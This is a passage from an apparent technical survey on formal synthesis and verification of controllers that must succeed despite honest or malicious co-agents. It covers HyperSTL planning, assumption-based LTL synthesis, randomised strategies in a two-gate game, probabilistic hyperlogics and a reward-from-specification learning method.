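Negative answers are more useful. On one of the grids, the obstacle has a path that blocks every path the robot could take. The obstacle can follow this path whatever the robot does, so no controller can guarantee success within the horizon, however much it observes. The method is therefore a quick way to discard specifications that no controller can guarantee to satisfy, before trying a method that needs more computation.

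### Proposing a plan and searching for a violation

A planner can return a usable plan if the formula begins with "there exists". *Task and motion planning of dynamic systems using hyperproperties* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) computes such plans for robots with continuous positions and speeds. Its specifications are in HyperSTL, which adds trace quantifiers to signal temporal logic (STL). STL resembles LTL, but its propositions are inequalities between real numbers, and its operators have time windows. For example, F[9,11] φ means that φ is true at some step from 9 to 11. Each formula also has a robustness value on each trace, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula by some margin and negative if the trace violates it.

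For a formula ∃π₁. ∀π₂. φ, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Find two sequences of control inputs, such as speeds and turning rates, whose trajectories together satisfy φ. The sequence for π₁ is the proposed plan. Put the sequence for π₂ on a list of challenges.
2. Keep the plan fixed, and search for the π₂ that makes the robustness value of φ as low as possible.
3. If even this value is positive, no π₂ violates the formula, so return the plan.
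4. Otherwise, add the new π₂ to the list and compute a plan that satisfies φ against every challenge on it. If there is no such plan, report that the task is impossible. If there is one, go back to step 2.

The algorithm can safely give up in step 4, because a plan that can't handle the trajectories on the list can't handle all trajectories either. In the parking game with one co-agent, step 1 might pair the plan "drive left" with a co-agent that parks on the right. Step 2 then finds a co-agent that parks on the left. No fixed plan handles both, so the algorithm reports that the task is impossible. A robot that looked before driving would succeed every time, but the algorithm searches only for fixed plans.

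For formulas with more alternations, such as ∃π₁. ∀π₂. ∃π₃. φ, finding a violation is itself a planning problem. The algorithm has to find a π₂ such that every π₃ violates φ, so it calls the same procedure on the negated formula.

If there are only finitely many possible inputs, the algorithm always ends with a correct answer. With continuous speeds, it could go on forever, so Zhao and colleagues stop it after a maximum number of rounds and call the task infeasible. In that case, "infeasible" means only that the search found nothing within that limit. A positive answer can also be wrong, because the optimiser in step 2 can stop at a local minimum and miss a violation.

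In the experiments, a robot in a 10-by-10 workspace visits two places at set times and then goes to one of several destinations. Zhao and colleagues report:

| Additional requirement | Quantifiers | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observer can't be sure four steps ahead that the robot will enter a secret destination | ∃∃ | 1 | 294.8 s |
| Three destinations remain plausible until shortly before arrival | ∃∃∃ | 1 | 845.9 s |
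| A friendly drone can recognise the destination two steps ahead | ∃∀ | 6 | 1,985.3 s |
| The robot completes its task and keeps its secret despite disturbances | ∃∀∃ | 11 | 1,035.5 s |

The last experiment used simpler, linear equations of motion, so its time isn't comparable to the others. In a separate test with a horizon of 50 steps, the times were 0.5 seconds for ∃∃, 5.1 for ∃∀, 6.8 for ∃∀∃ and 60.3 for ∃∀∃∀.

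The secrecy results assume an observer who knows the robot's equations of motion and its task, but not its plan. As in the earlier example with two depots, an observer with a copy of the plan would know the destination from the start.

The experiment with disturbances is the closest to robustness against a malicious co-agent. In it, π₂ can be any trajectory that results if something pushes the robot off its planned path by a limited amount at each step. The formula covers deliberate pushes as well as accidental ones, so a plan that satisfies it also withstands a co-agent whose pushes stay within the limit. But the plan never corrects for a push that has already happened, so it must leave enough room for all of them, and no such plan exists if the pushes can add up to more than the task tolerates. If the pushes have known probabilities, the model becomes a Markov decision process, which the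 section on randomised policies covers.

### Assumptions about the co-agents

When synthesis fails because the co-agents are too powerful, a designer can assume limits on their behaviour. In the two-gate game, no deterministic controller can guarantee success against an unrestricted co-agent. Suppose, however, that the co-agent never picks the same gate twice in a row, perhaps because its barrier needs a round to reset, but can be malicious in every other respect. A controller that always picks left then passes by the second round, because a co-agent that picks left in round one must switch to right in round two.

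Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, define an assumption Θ as a set of strategies for each co-agent. The controller's strategy *s* enforces a goal under Θ if the goal is true on every play in which the controller follows *s* and each co-agent follows some strategy from its set:

∃s. ∀m ∈ Θ. ψ[π : (s, m)]

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) suggested using sets of strategies instead of sets of traces for systems with several agents.

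A synthesis algorithm can't go through infinitely many strategies one by one, so Aminof and colleagues turn the assumption back into a condition on traces. Let Cns(Θ) be the set of plays that could have come from co-agents following strategies in Θ. They show that *s* enforces the goal under Θ exactly if it enforces

Cns(Θ) → ψ

against all co-agents, without any assumption. The proof is short. If *s* enforces the implication and the co-agents follow strategies in Θ, the resulting play is in Cns(Θ), so the goal is true on it. Conversely, suppose that *s* enforces the goal under Θ, and take any play of *s* that is in Cns(Θ). Some strategies in Θ agree with the co-agents' moves on this play, so *s* and those strategies together produce it. The goal must therefore be true on it.

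In the example, Cns(Θ) contains the plays on which the co-agent never repeats a pick, and the implication is "if the co-agent never repeats a pick, the controller passes". If goals and assumptions are in LTL, automata that read single traces can represent both Cns(Θ) and the implication. Synthesis is then 2EXPTIME-complete, like LTL synthesis without assumptions, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

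### Winning by breaking the assumption

An implication is also true if its first half is false. Suppose that a truck stands in front of the only gate, and the designer writes

F clear → F passed

to say that the controller must pass if the truck eventually leaves. A controller can satisfy this by parking behind the truck forever. The truck can't leave, the assumption is false, and the formula is true, although nobody ever gets through the gate.

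Switching to sets of strategies doesn't fix a bad assumption. The designer could assume that the truck follows a strategy that guarantees it leaves, whatever the controller does. Since the controller can block the truck, no such strategy exists, so the truck's set is empty. As Aminof and colleagues note, every controller then enforces every goal, because the formula quantifies over an empty set.

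Under the definition in terms of strategies, the thing to check is whether the co-agent can keep the assumption true by itself. *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) requires this of its assumptions. If it holds, the controller can't win just by breaking the assumption, because whatever *s* does, some co-agent strategy keeps the assumption true, and the controller must reach its goal on that play.

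Checking this is itself a synthesis problem, with the co-agent as the controller. For the truck, the designer could assume "whenever there is room behind the truck, it leaves at the next step". If the truck moves first in each round, it can always comply. The controller that parks behind the truck now violates the specification. It never leaves any room, so the assumption is true, but the controller still doesn't pass. A controller that keeps its distance satisfies the specification.

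The two ways of writing assumptions can differ even when the co-agent is able to comply. For example, a truck that must eventually leave may have a choice between a safe route and a narrow lane where the controller could trap it. If the truck enters the lane and the controller lets it through, "F clear" is true on that trace. But no strategy that guarantees leaving would enter the lane, so the play isn't in Cns(Θ) and the controller has no obligations on it. The assumption about strategies therefore restricts the truck more and leaves the controller fewer plays to handle.

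### Which co-agents the assumption covers

The designer can rely on honest agents' specifications, but an assumption about a malicious agent needs other justification, such as the barrier that takes a round to reset. A mixed system therefore needs an assumption that restricts the honest co-agents but allows the malicious ones any strategy.

If the controller doesn't know which co-agents are malicious, the designer can write one such assumption for each possible coalition. A controller handles every coalition if and only if it reaches the goal on every play that fits at least one of these assumptions. With ten co-agents of which at most three are malicious, these are the plays on which at least seven co-agents have acted as honest ones could. One synthesis problem covers all 120 coalitions of three. However, strategies in this framework see every earlier move, so it doesn't cover cases where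 the controller can't observe some of those moves.

An honest co-agent's behaviour may depend on its own assumptions. For example, a truck might promise to clear the gate only if a second truck gives way. In the 2025 paper, the co-agents make assumptions about their physical surroundings but not about each other. The 2026 paper allows assumptions about assumptions to any depth, including circular or mutually contradictory ones, without raising the worst-case complexity.

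When assumptions are nested, the more the first truck assumes about the second, the more strategies count as keeping the first truck's promise, and the controller has to cope with all of them. If the first truck assumes something impossible, any behaviour keeps its promise, so the controller can't rely on that promise for anything.

### When an assumption fails

Once a co-agent has made a move that no strategy in its set allows, Cns(Θ) → ψ is true whatever happens next. The synthesised controller may then do anything, including driving into a wall. A designer can prevent this by separating what must always hold from what depends on the assumption:

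safe ∧ (Cns(Θ) → ψ)

Here "safe" might mean that the controller never causes a collision. The controller must ensure this even if its co-agents break every promise, so the formula may have no solution even when the implication alone has one.

It also helps to know when an assumption has failed. Aminof and colleagues show how to detect, from the moves made so far, whether an agent has violated its specification, and which agent it was. Their method doesn't require access to the agent's program, so it also works for agents that run on neural networks. But it detects only violations that are visible in the moves, so it can't identify a malicious co-agent that has behaved like an honest one so far.

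Sometimes no controller can guarantee the goal, even under the assumptions. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) therefore also considers best-effort strategies, those that no other strategy dominates. Synthesising a best-effort strategy is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case it is no easier than synthesising one that guarantees the goal.

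## Randomised policies and comparisons of probability

No deterministic controller can guarantee success in the two-gate game, and best-effort synthesis doesn't help, because no sequence of picks dominates another. The controller can do better by tossing a fair coin in each round to pick a gate. Whichever gate the co-agent picks, the two picks are equal with probability one half, so the controller fails in all *H* rounds with probability 2^(−H) and passes with probability 1 − 2^(−H), which is 0.875 for *H* = 3.

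No policy guarantees a higher probability than the fair coin, because if the co-agent also tosses a fair coin, every controller passes with probability one half per round, which again gives 0.875 in three rounds. With deterministic strategies, the order of the quantifiers matters, since ∃s. ∀m is false in this game and ∀m. ∃s is true. If both agents may randomise, the highest probability the controller can guarantee is 0.875 in either order. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order makes no difference to the guaranteed value in any finite two-player zero-sum game with randomised strategies.

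A designer who expects mostly honest co-agents may prefer a biased coin. Suppose the honest co-agent always blocks the left gate, and the controller picks right with probability *p* ≥ 0.5 in every round. It passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^H if the co-agent is honest. The worst co-agent always blocks right, which leaves 1 − p^H. For *H* = 3:

| *p* | Honest co-agent | Worst co-agent | Degradation |
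|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.936 | 0.784 | 0.152 |
| 0.8 | 0.992 | 0.488 | 0.504 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Using the same bias in every round is a poor choice, though, because once both agents pick right, the controller knows that the co-agent isn't honest and should toss a fair coin from then on. A better policy chooses the round of its first right pick at random (round one with probability 4/7, round two with 2/7, round three with 1/7) and picks left before that. With this policy, the controller always passes an honest co-agent. To stop the controller, an attacker has to guess the round of the first right pick and then match the fair coin in every remaining round. The attacker succeeds with probability 4/7 · 1/4 if it guesses round one, 2/7 · 1/2 for round two and 1/7 for round three. Each of these is 1/7, so the controller passes with probability at least 6/7, or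 about 0.857. No policy that always passes the honest co-agent does better, because the three probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one product raises another.

### Who sees the draws

If the co-agent sees each draw before it picks, it blocks the gate the controller has drawn, and every policy guarantees 0. If it sees the draw only after the round, the fair coin still guarantees 0.875, because later tosses don't depend on earlier ones.

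Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, call a strategy behavioural if it randomises each action and mixed if it randomises only its starting memory state. A mixed strategy for the two-gate game draws all three picks before round one and then carries them out. This is as good as tossing a coin in each round if the attacker can't look inside the controller. If the attacker can read the controller's memory before each round, the mixed strategy guarantees 0, while the behavioural one still guarantees 0.875. Similarly, a copy of the controller's software doesn't help the attacker if the controller tosses real coins, but it reveals every pick if the controller uses a pseudo-random generator with its seed in the program.

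A specification must therefore state when each random draw happens and which agents see it. The formula ∃s. ∀m. P(F passed) ≥ 0.875 leaves both details to the game model, so two designers can agree on the formula and still mean different things by it.

### Whether compared runs share their draws

A comparison of two probabilities doesn't depend on how the random draws in the two runs are related. For the policy with *p* = 0.8, the degradation is 0.992 − 0.488 = 0.504 regardless. A requirement on pairs of runs does depend on how the draws are related.

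Suppose the controller uses the fair coin and is required to pass no later in the attacked run than in the honest run. Suppose also that the attacker always blocks left, exactly as an honest co-agent would. If the two runs share their draws, they are identical and the requirement is certain to hold. If each run has its own draws, the controller passes at the same time in both with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64 = 22/64, and the remaining probability is split evenly between passing earlier and passing later in the attacked run. The controller therefore violates the requirement with probability 21/64, about 0.33, even though the attacker behaves honestly.

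Shared random draws hold luck constant, which shows what an attack changes on a given day, while independent draws suit an operator comparing the records of two different days. The logics below use independent draws, so a designer who wants shared ones has to build both runs into a single model with one source of randomness.

### Markov decision processes and stochastic games

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions and a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action available in it. A strategy in an MDP is usually called a scheduler. Fixing the scheduler leaves chance as the only source of uncertainty, so the result is a Markov chain, in which "F goal" has a definite probability.

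A stochastic game is an MDP with several agents. It can be turn-based or concurrent. In a concurrent game, the agents move simultaneously, and the distribution over next states depends on their joint action. The two-gate game is concurrent, and all its randomness comes from the strategies.

Fixing the controller's policy turns a stochastic game into an MDP whose scheduler is the malicious coalition. With *p* = 0.8, the attacker has two actions in each round. "Block right" leads to "passed" with probability 0.2 and to the next round with probability 0.8, and "block left" reverses these probabilities. The controller's draw is now part of the transition probabilities, so the attacker must choose an action without seeing it. The attacker's best response is the scheduler that minimises the probability of reaching "passed". It can be deterministic, and standard algorithms find it in polynomial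 time. If the policy has memory, the states of the MDP must include that memory.

This treats the coalition as one agent whose members share everything they see, which is again the safe assumption.

### Logics that compare probabilities

Two logics for MDPs, HyperPCTL and PHL, can compare probabilities across runs. HyperPCTL quantifies first over schedulers and then over the states where runs begin, and it can nest probability statements inside one another. PHL also quantifies first over schedulers, and then allows comparisons between the probabilities of LTL formulas, as well as hyperproperties without probabilities. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) points out that no algorithm can model-check all formulas of either logic.

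In an MDP, one scheduler makes all the choices in a run. A controller and an attacker who act in the same run and have separate strategies need a stochastic game. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* introduces a logic for this purpose, HyperSt², which covers turn-based games. Its formulas have three layers:

- State quantifiers, ∀q and ∃q, choose the state in which a run begins. The name *q* then stands for that run.
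- Strategy quantifiers choose strategies for a coalition. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_q means that *A* has some strategy in run *q*, and ‖A‖_q means "for every strategy of *A* in run *q*". With two names in the subscript, *A* follows the same strategy in both runs.
- Below the quantifiers, the formula compares probabilities such as P(F goal_q), and it can add or multiply them first.

If agent 1 is the controller and agent 2 the co-agent, the following formula states that the controller has an optimal strategy:

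∀q. ∀q′. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_q ‖1‖_q′ ‖2‖_{q,q′} (init_q ∧ init_q′) → P(F goal_q) ≥ P(F goal_q′)

Both runs begin in the initial state, and the co-agents use the same strategy in both. For every such co-agent strategy, the controller's strategy in *q* must do at least as well as any strategy in *q*′. This is the low-regret requirement with a permitted regret of zero and probabilities in place of steps.

Like low regret, it judges the controller with hindsight. In the announcement game, where the controller names a gate and succeeds if the co-agent then picks it, no strategy qualifies. Even a fair coin gives only one half against a co-agent that always picks the same gate, where the right announcement would give 1. A designer who wants the best worst case instead can let the co-agent respond to each strategy separately:

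∀q. ∀q′. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_q ‖1‖_q′ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩_q′ ‖2‖_q (init_q ∧ init_q′) → P(F goal_q) ≥ P(F goal_q′)

For every rival strategy, there must now be a co-agent against which the rival's probability is no higher than the chosen strategy's probability against any co-agent. Every strategy in the announcement game meets this condition, because a co-agent that contradicts every announcement holds every strategy's probability to 0.

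HyperSt² can also express Nash equilibria. On games without chance, it includes all of HyperATL\* and all HyperSL formulas except those that give one strategy to several agents. The difficulty of model checking depends on which strategies the quantifiers range over. If strategies may use unlimited memory and randomness, model checking is undecidable. With a fixed limit on memory, it becomes decidable because an algorithm can translate the question into one about polynomials over the real numbers. If strategies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, an algorithm can try them all. This takes at most exponential time, and the problem is PSPACE-hard. If the number of state quantifiers is also fixed, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

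Trying every strategy takes a lot of computation, even in a small model. Suppose each of two agents owns ten states with two actions each, and so has 1,024 such strategies. The first formula above has three strategy quantifiers, which gives about a billion combinations. For each one, the algorithm has to solve up to 400 linear equations, one for every pair of states that the two runs can be in.

HyperSt² does not cover the two-gate game, because the game's agents move simultaneously. A turn-based version would guarantee the controller a value of 0 or 1, depending on who moves first, rather than the correct 0.875. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games* leaves concurrent games to future work.

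### A controller that recognises the honest copy

An obvious way to write bounded degradation is to put an honest and an attacked copy of the system into one model. In the honest copy, the co-agents have no choices and behave as they should. In the attacked copy, they can do anything. With *δ* for the permitted loss, the requirement becomes

∀q. ∀q′. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_{q,q′} ‖2‖_{q,q′} (attacked_q ∧ honest_q′) → P(F goal_q) ≥ P(F goal_q′) − δ

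where "attacked" and "honest" label the two start states. The subscript gives the controller the same strategy in both copies, which seems to be exactly what bounded degradation needs. But a strategy with memory can remember where it started. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, prove the general fact for MDPs: for any two schedulers and any two different start states, a single scheduler exists that reaches its targets with the first scheduler's probabilities from one state and with the second's from the other. The shared name in the formula therefore imposes nothing at all.

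The two-gate game shows how this leads to a false guarantee. Suppose the designer requires certain success with an honest co-agent and a degradation of at most 0.13. A controller that can distinguish the two copies always picks right in the honest one and tosses a fair coin in the attacked one. Its success probabilities are 1 and 0.875, a degradation of 0.125, so the requirement appears achievable. In the real system, the controller is not told which copy it is in, and the smallest degradation compatible with certain success is 1/7, about 0.143, so the requirement cannot be met.

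Forbidding memory doesn't solve the problem, because the two copies consist of different states. Even a strategy that depends only on the current state can therefore behave differently in each copy.

One repair is to start both runs in the same state and let the co-agent's behaviour make the difference:

∀q. ∀q′. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_{q,q′} ‖2‖_q ‖2‖_q′ (init_q ∧ init_q′ ∧ P(G honest_q′) = 1) → P(F goal_q) ≥ P(F goal_q′) − δ

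Now the controller can react to an attack only after it has begun. The proposition "honest" still needs to be defined carefully, because strategies in HyperSt² can depend on the whole state. If the proposition changes value before the attack has any visible effect, the controller can detect the attack too early.

The alternative is to keep the two copies and limit what the controller observes. Berthon and colleagues give every agent an observation function, which maps each state to what the agent perceives. If corresponding states in the two copies produce the same observation, the controller must treat them alike until the co-agents behave differently in the two copies.

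### Checking a fixed policy

None of this is a problem once the designer has fixed the controller's policy. The only scheduler left is the attacker, who may well know that it is attacking. For a fixed policy, bounded degradation reads

∀σ. Pr_attacked(F goal) − Pr_honest(F goal) ≥ −δ

where *σ* is the attacker's scheduler. With *p* = 0.8 in the two-gate game, the left side can be as low as −0.504, so the policy satisfies the requirement for *δ* = 0.51 but not for *δ* = 0.5.

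The method that Gerlach and colleagues published in 2025 covers this formula. It decides whether schedulers exist that make a weighted sum of reachability probabilities larger than, equal to or different from a given number. For a "for all" statement, it looks for a counterexample. It has four steps:

1. Treat each combination of a start state and a scheduler separately. The fact that makes two copies dangerous in a controller's specification is useful here, because it means that the combinations don't constrain each other.
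2. Record in each state which targets the run has already visited, and pay a reward equal to a target's weight on the first visit. The expected total reward then equals the weighted sum of probabilities.
3. Compute the largest and, if necessary, the smallest expected reward by linear programming.
4. Add up the results for all combinations. The largest total settles whether the sum can exceed the given number. For equality, the number has to lie between the smallest and the largest total.

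If the target value lies between the minimum and maximum that schedulers can achieve, a scheduler can attain it exactly by tossing a suitably biased coin at the start and then following either the minimising or the maximising scheduler. Randomness makes the computation easier here. Even deciding whether some deterministic, memoryless scheduler reaches two targets with equal probability is NP-complete.

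Each additional target can double the number of states in step 2, and the general problem is PSPACE-hard. But the method takes polynomial time if the number of targets is fixed, or if runs never leave a target once they reach it. The degradation formula meets both conditions when "goal" marks states that the run never leaves. On benchmarks that tools for the more general logics can also handle, the method was orders of magnitude faster than those tools.

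Gerlach and colleagues motivate their method with an example that is relevant to any controller that relies on random bits. Suppose each bit is 0 with a probability between 0.59 and 0.61, and the exact value may change from bit to bit, possibly because an attacker changes it. Von Neumann's procedure removes a constant bias by taking two bits, using the first if they differ, and trying again if they are equal. With a changing bias the result is no longer perfectly fair, but Gerlach and colleagues' method verifies that the probabilities of the two outcomes differ by at most 0.05 whatever the attacker does.

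A direct calculation gives 0.042, so the more likely outcome has a probability of at most 0.521. In the three-round two-gate game, a controller that uses the raw bits passes with probability at least 1 − 0.61³ = 0.773. With von Neumann's trick it passes with probability at least 0.859, close to the 0.875 it would achieve with a fair coin.

Gerlach and colleagues (2026) extend the method to combinations of several comparisons and to events that must happen infinitely often. One of their examples contains a misbehaving agent. Processes in a ring hold tokens, and a scheduler chooses which process acts next. The chosen process passes its token to its left or right neighbour with equal probability, and tokens that meet merge. The usual requirement is that exactly one token eventually remains, with probability 1.

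Now suppose one process never passes on its token. All other tokens eventually end up with it, so the usual worst-case guarantee still holds, because it concerns only the number of tokens and not who holds them. But no other process ever holds the token again. This violates the comparative requirement that any two neighbours have the same probability of holding a token infinitely often.

These methods don't allow quantifier alternation, so they can find the best attack on a given policy but can't search for a policy that withstands every attack.

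### Searching for a policy

Early tools for probabilistic hyperlogics scaled badly. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced a search based on abstraction that handles formulas comparing the probabilities of separate runs. In *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025), Pontiggia, Macák and colleagues apply the idea to formulas that relate runs step by step. They use their logic, PHyperLTL, to specify policies for several agents that move in copies of the same MDP and can't see each other.

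The abstraction is an imaginary central planner that sees all the agents. The search works as follows:

1. Combine the copies with an automaton for the temporal formula, and compute the central planner's best policy.
2. If even this policy falls short of the required probability, no solution exists, since real agents know less than the planner.
3. Otherwise, check the policy for consistency. An agent must choose the same action whenever its own state is the same, wherever the others are. Two agents that share a policy must also choose the same action in the same state.
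4. If the policy is consistent, split it into one policy per agent and return these. If not, take two conflicting actions *a* and *b*, and divide the problem into three: one where the agent must choose *a* in that state, one where it must choose *b*, and one where it may choose neither. Continue with each of them.

When two runs pass through the same states, the consistency check also stops a shared policy from behaving differently in them just because one is under attack. The search finds only memoryless policies unless the designer adds memory to the model's states.

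Pontiggia and colleagues tested their tool, PHSynt, on robots in grids where any move can go astray or end the run for good:

| Task | Grid | Memory | Time | Probability found | Central planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive at the same step despite a slip | 19 × 11 | none | 15 s | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Two robots meet at a given cell | 19 × 11 | none | 9 s\* | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Two robots meet at a given cell | 19 × 11 | 1 bit | 47 s\* | 0.56 | 0.57 |
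| Hide the starting point | 4 × 4 | none | under 1 s | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Hide the starting point | 4 × 4 | 1 bit | 1,677 s | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| An intruder changes who arrives first | 4 × 4 | none | 80 s | 0.69 | 0.71 |

\* The search did not finish within an hour. The time is when it found its best result.

On the large meeting task, one bit of memory almost doubles the probability of success. Inf-JESP, an existing planner for such problems, reached a success probability of only 0.17 on this task after about two hours.

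The first task comes closest to bounded degradation. One policy controls two runs from the same starting point, and if the robot slips in exactly one of them, it must still arrive at the same step in both. But the slip is an accident with a known probability. PHyperLTL cannot express "there is a policy such that, for every attacker", because Pontiggia and colleagues assume a cooperative environment.

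In the task with the intruder, for example, the search chooses both the intruder's policies and the policy of the robot that suffers the interference. The result of 0.69 therefore shows that some robot policy can be interfered with, but not whether a better one could resist. The task also shows how fast the models grow, since it compares four copies of a grid with 22 states and the combined model has about 51,000 states.

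PHyperLTL is undecidable too, even for formulas with a single statement about probability. PHSynt avoids this by limiting the memory.

### When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

The probabilities in a model usually come from data, so they are only approximately right. Berthon and colleagues study guarantees that survive such errors. Their models are concurrent, so the two-gate game fits without changes, and the worst-case guarantee is

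⟨⟨controller⟩⟩_{≥0.875} F passed

This formula is in PATL, the probabilistic version of ATL. The controller's strategy has limited memory and depends only on its observations, while the co-agents may use unlimited memory. Model checking is undecidable without the limit on the controller's memory.

In one of their examples, two companies share a river. In each step, a company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats, the quality becomes high or low with probability 0.5 each. A single company can therefore guarantee high quality in the next step with probability 0.5, even if the other pollutes. If every probability may be off by 0.05, the guarantee falls to 0.45. Both companies together can guarantee 0.95.

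Errors can also depend on each other. In a second version, the river recovers from normal quality with probability 0.5 + *x* and stays at high quality with probability 0.75 − *x*, where *x* is an unknown number between 0 and 0.25. A company that always treats its water then achieves high quality after two steps with probability at least (0.5 + *x*)(0.75 − *x*), which is never below 0.375. If the two errors were independent, the worst case would be 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. An analysis that ignores the dependence still gives a valid lower bound, but it rejects some systems that are good enough.

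Berthon and colleagues place the model-checking problem in Σ₂ᵖ, just above NP, when errors are independent and of a fixed size, or when there is a fixed number of shared unknowns like *x*. If the number of unknowns is unlimited, the problem is in a harder class, defined by formulas over the real numbers with three alternating blocks of quantifiers. These bounds are theoretical and come without an implementation.

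The two Σ₂ᵖ results allow only deterministic strategies for the coalition in the formula, and a deterministic controller guarantees 0 in the two-gate game. A designer can get around this by moving the coin from the strategy into the model. The controller receives a third action, "toss", and the model draws the gate at random while the co-agent picks. "Always toss" is a deterministic strategy, and it guarantees 0.875. However, the coin is now also subject to errors in the model's probabilities. If each side's probability may be off by 0.05, the guarantee over three rounds falls to 1 − 0.55³, about 0.834.

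### Games with a fixed number of rounds

PATL, like ATL\*, can't compare an attacked run with an honest one. HyperSt² can, but only for turn-based games. For a concurrent game with a fixed number of rounds, a designer can instead find the controller by linear programming.

The variables are the probabilities with which the controller plays each sequence of its own actions, given what it may observe along the way. The probability of success against the honest co-agent is a linear function of these variables. The condition that the controller succeeds with probability at least *t* against every co-agent can also be written as a set of linear inequalities, by a standard result about two-player games in which the players forget nothing. Bounded degradation adds the requirement that *t* is at least the honest probability minus *δ*. The program maximises the honest probability under these constraints.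 For three rounds of the two-gate game and *δ* = 1/7, the maximum is 1, and the policy with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 attains it.

The controller does not have to recognise the honest co-agent in advance, because the same variables appear in both parts of the comparison. However, the number of variables can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, H. The two-gate game needs 2^(H+1) − 2 variables for the controller's sequences, which is 14 for three rounds and about two million for twenty.

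## Training a policy on the specification

Linear programming requires a complete model of the game, including the transition probabilities, which are unknown in many real environments. Reinforcement learning works without them. A learner acts in a simulator, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward.

Designers usually write the reward by hand, which is difficult when agents depend on each other. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) gives the example of two robots on a 3-by-3 grid. A firefighter has to put out three fires, and a medic has to rescue two victims, one of them in a burning cell. The robots must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may enter a burning cell only after the firefighter has been there. With a reward of +50 for each fire, +10 for each victim and −100 for breaking either rule,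 the firefighter takes the shortest route past the fires, and the medic has to pace back and forth to stay within range. The paper's method, HypRL, computes the reward from a HyperLTL formula instead.

### From a formula to a reward

The requirement for the two robots has the form ∀π. ∃π′. ψ, where π is the firefighter's trace and π′ is the medic's. HypRL trains policies for it in four steps:

1. Replace π′ by a Skolem function of π, which a neural network will learn. At each step the network receives only the part of π that has already happened, so the function it learns is causal, although the formula would allow foresight.
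2. Translate ψ into a function that gives every pair of finite traces a robustness value.
3. After each step of a run, compute the robustness value of the two traces so far. This number is the reward.
4. Train both policies with a standard algorithm, such as DQN, which estimates how good each action is and picks the best, or PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly.

Robustness values start from comparisons between numbers and combine them by minima and maxima:

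| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| x < c | c − x |
| ¬φ | minus the value of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G φ | the smallest value of φ from now on |
| F φ | the largest value of φ from now on |
| φ U ψ | at each position, the smaller of ψ's value there and φ's lowest value before it; then the largest of these |

In another of the experiments, two robots have to reach their own goals without colliding:

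∀π. ∃π′. F(goal₁)_π ∧ F(goal₂)_π′ ∧ G(apart)

HypRL scores each goal as 1 minus the robot's distance from it, and "apart" as the distance between the robots minus 1. Distances count horizontal and vertical steps. Suppose the first robot moves from (0, 0) to its goal at (2, 0), while the second moves in the opposite direction from (2, 1) to its goal at (0, 1):

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | goal₁ | goal₂ | apart |
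|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Eventually" takes the largest value in each goal column, which is 1 for both. "Always" takes the smallest value in the last column, which is 0. The robustness value of the pair is the minimum of 1, 1 and 0, which is 0. If the second robot had travelled one row further up, with its goal there too, the value would be 1. If the robots had been in the same cell at step 1, the value would be at most −1.

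The robots in the table never collide and both arrive, so they satisfy the formula, but they don't get the best score. The score for "apart" is positive only if the robots are more than one step from each other, which is a stricter condition than the formula's. Choices like this are effectively part of the specification, even though they aren't written in the formula.

Taking the minimum also hides progress. If one robot is five steps from its goal and the other is three, their scores are −4 and −2, and the reward is the lower of the two, −4. The second robot can reach its goal without changing the reward.

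A higher average robustness value doesn't always mean a higher probability of satisfying the formula either. If G(apart) is the only requirement, a policy that always keeps the robots at least two steps apart, and sometimes exactly two, scores 1 and never causes a collision. Another policy keeps them eight steps apart in nine runs out of ten and makes them collide in the tenth. Its average is 0.9 · 7 − 0.1 = 6.2, so a learner that maximises the average will favour the second policy. Hsu and colleagues prove that optimal policies for the formula with Skolem functions also maximise the probability of satisfying the original formula. But they define "optimal" by the probability that the robustness value approaches its maximum, while their training algorithms maximise expected reward.

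### Faster, but without a guarantee

Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions during learning. Both used CQ-learning, in which agents first learn separately and later take each other into account. HypRL used a ∀∀ version of the formula in the separate phase and the ∀∃ formula only afterwards. The table gives averages over ten runs with 1,000 training episodes each:

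| Map | Steps, plain | Steps, shield | Steps, HypRL | Collisions, plain | Collisions, shield | Collisions, HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 | 17.4 | 7.58 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.46 | 75.2 | 11.90 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.99 | 11.50 | 12.48 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.28 | 33.46 | 23.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

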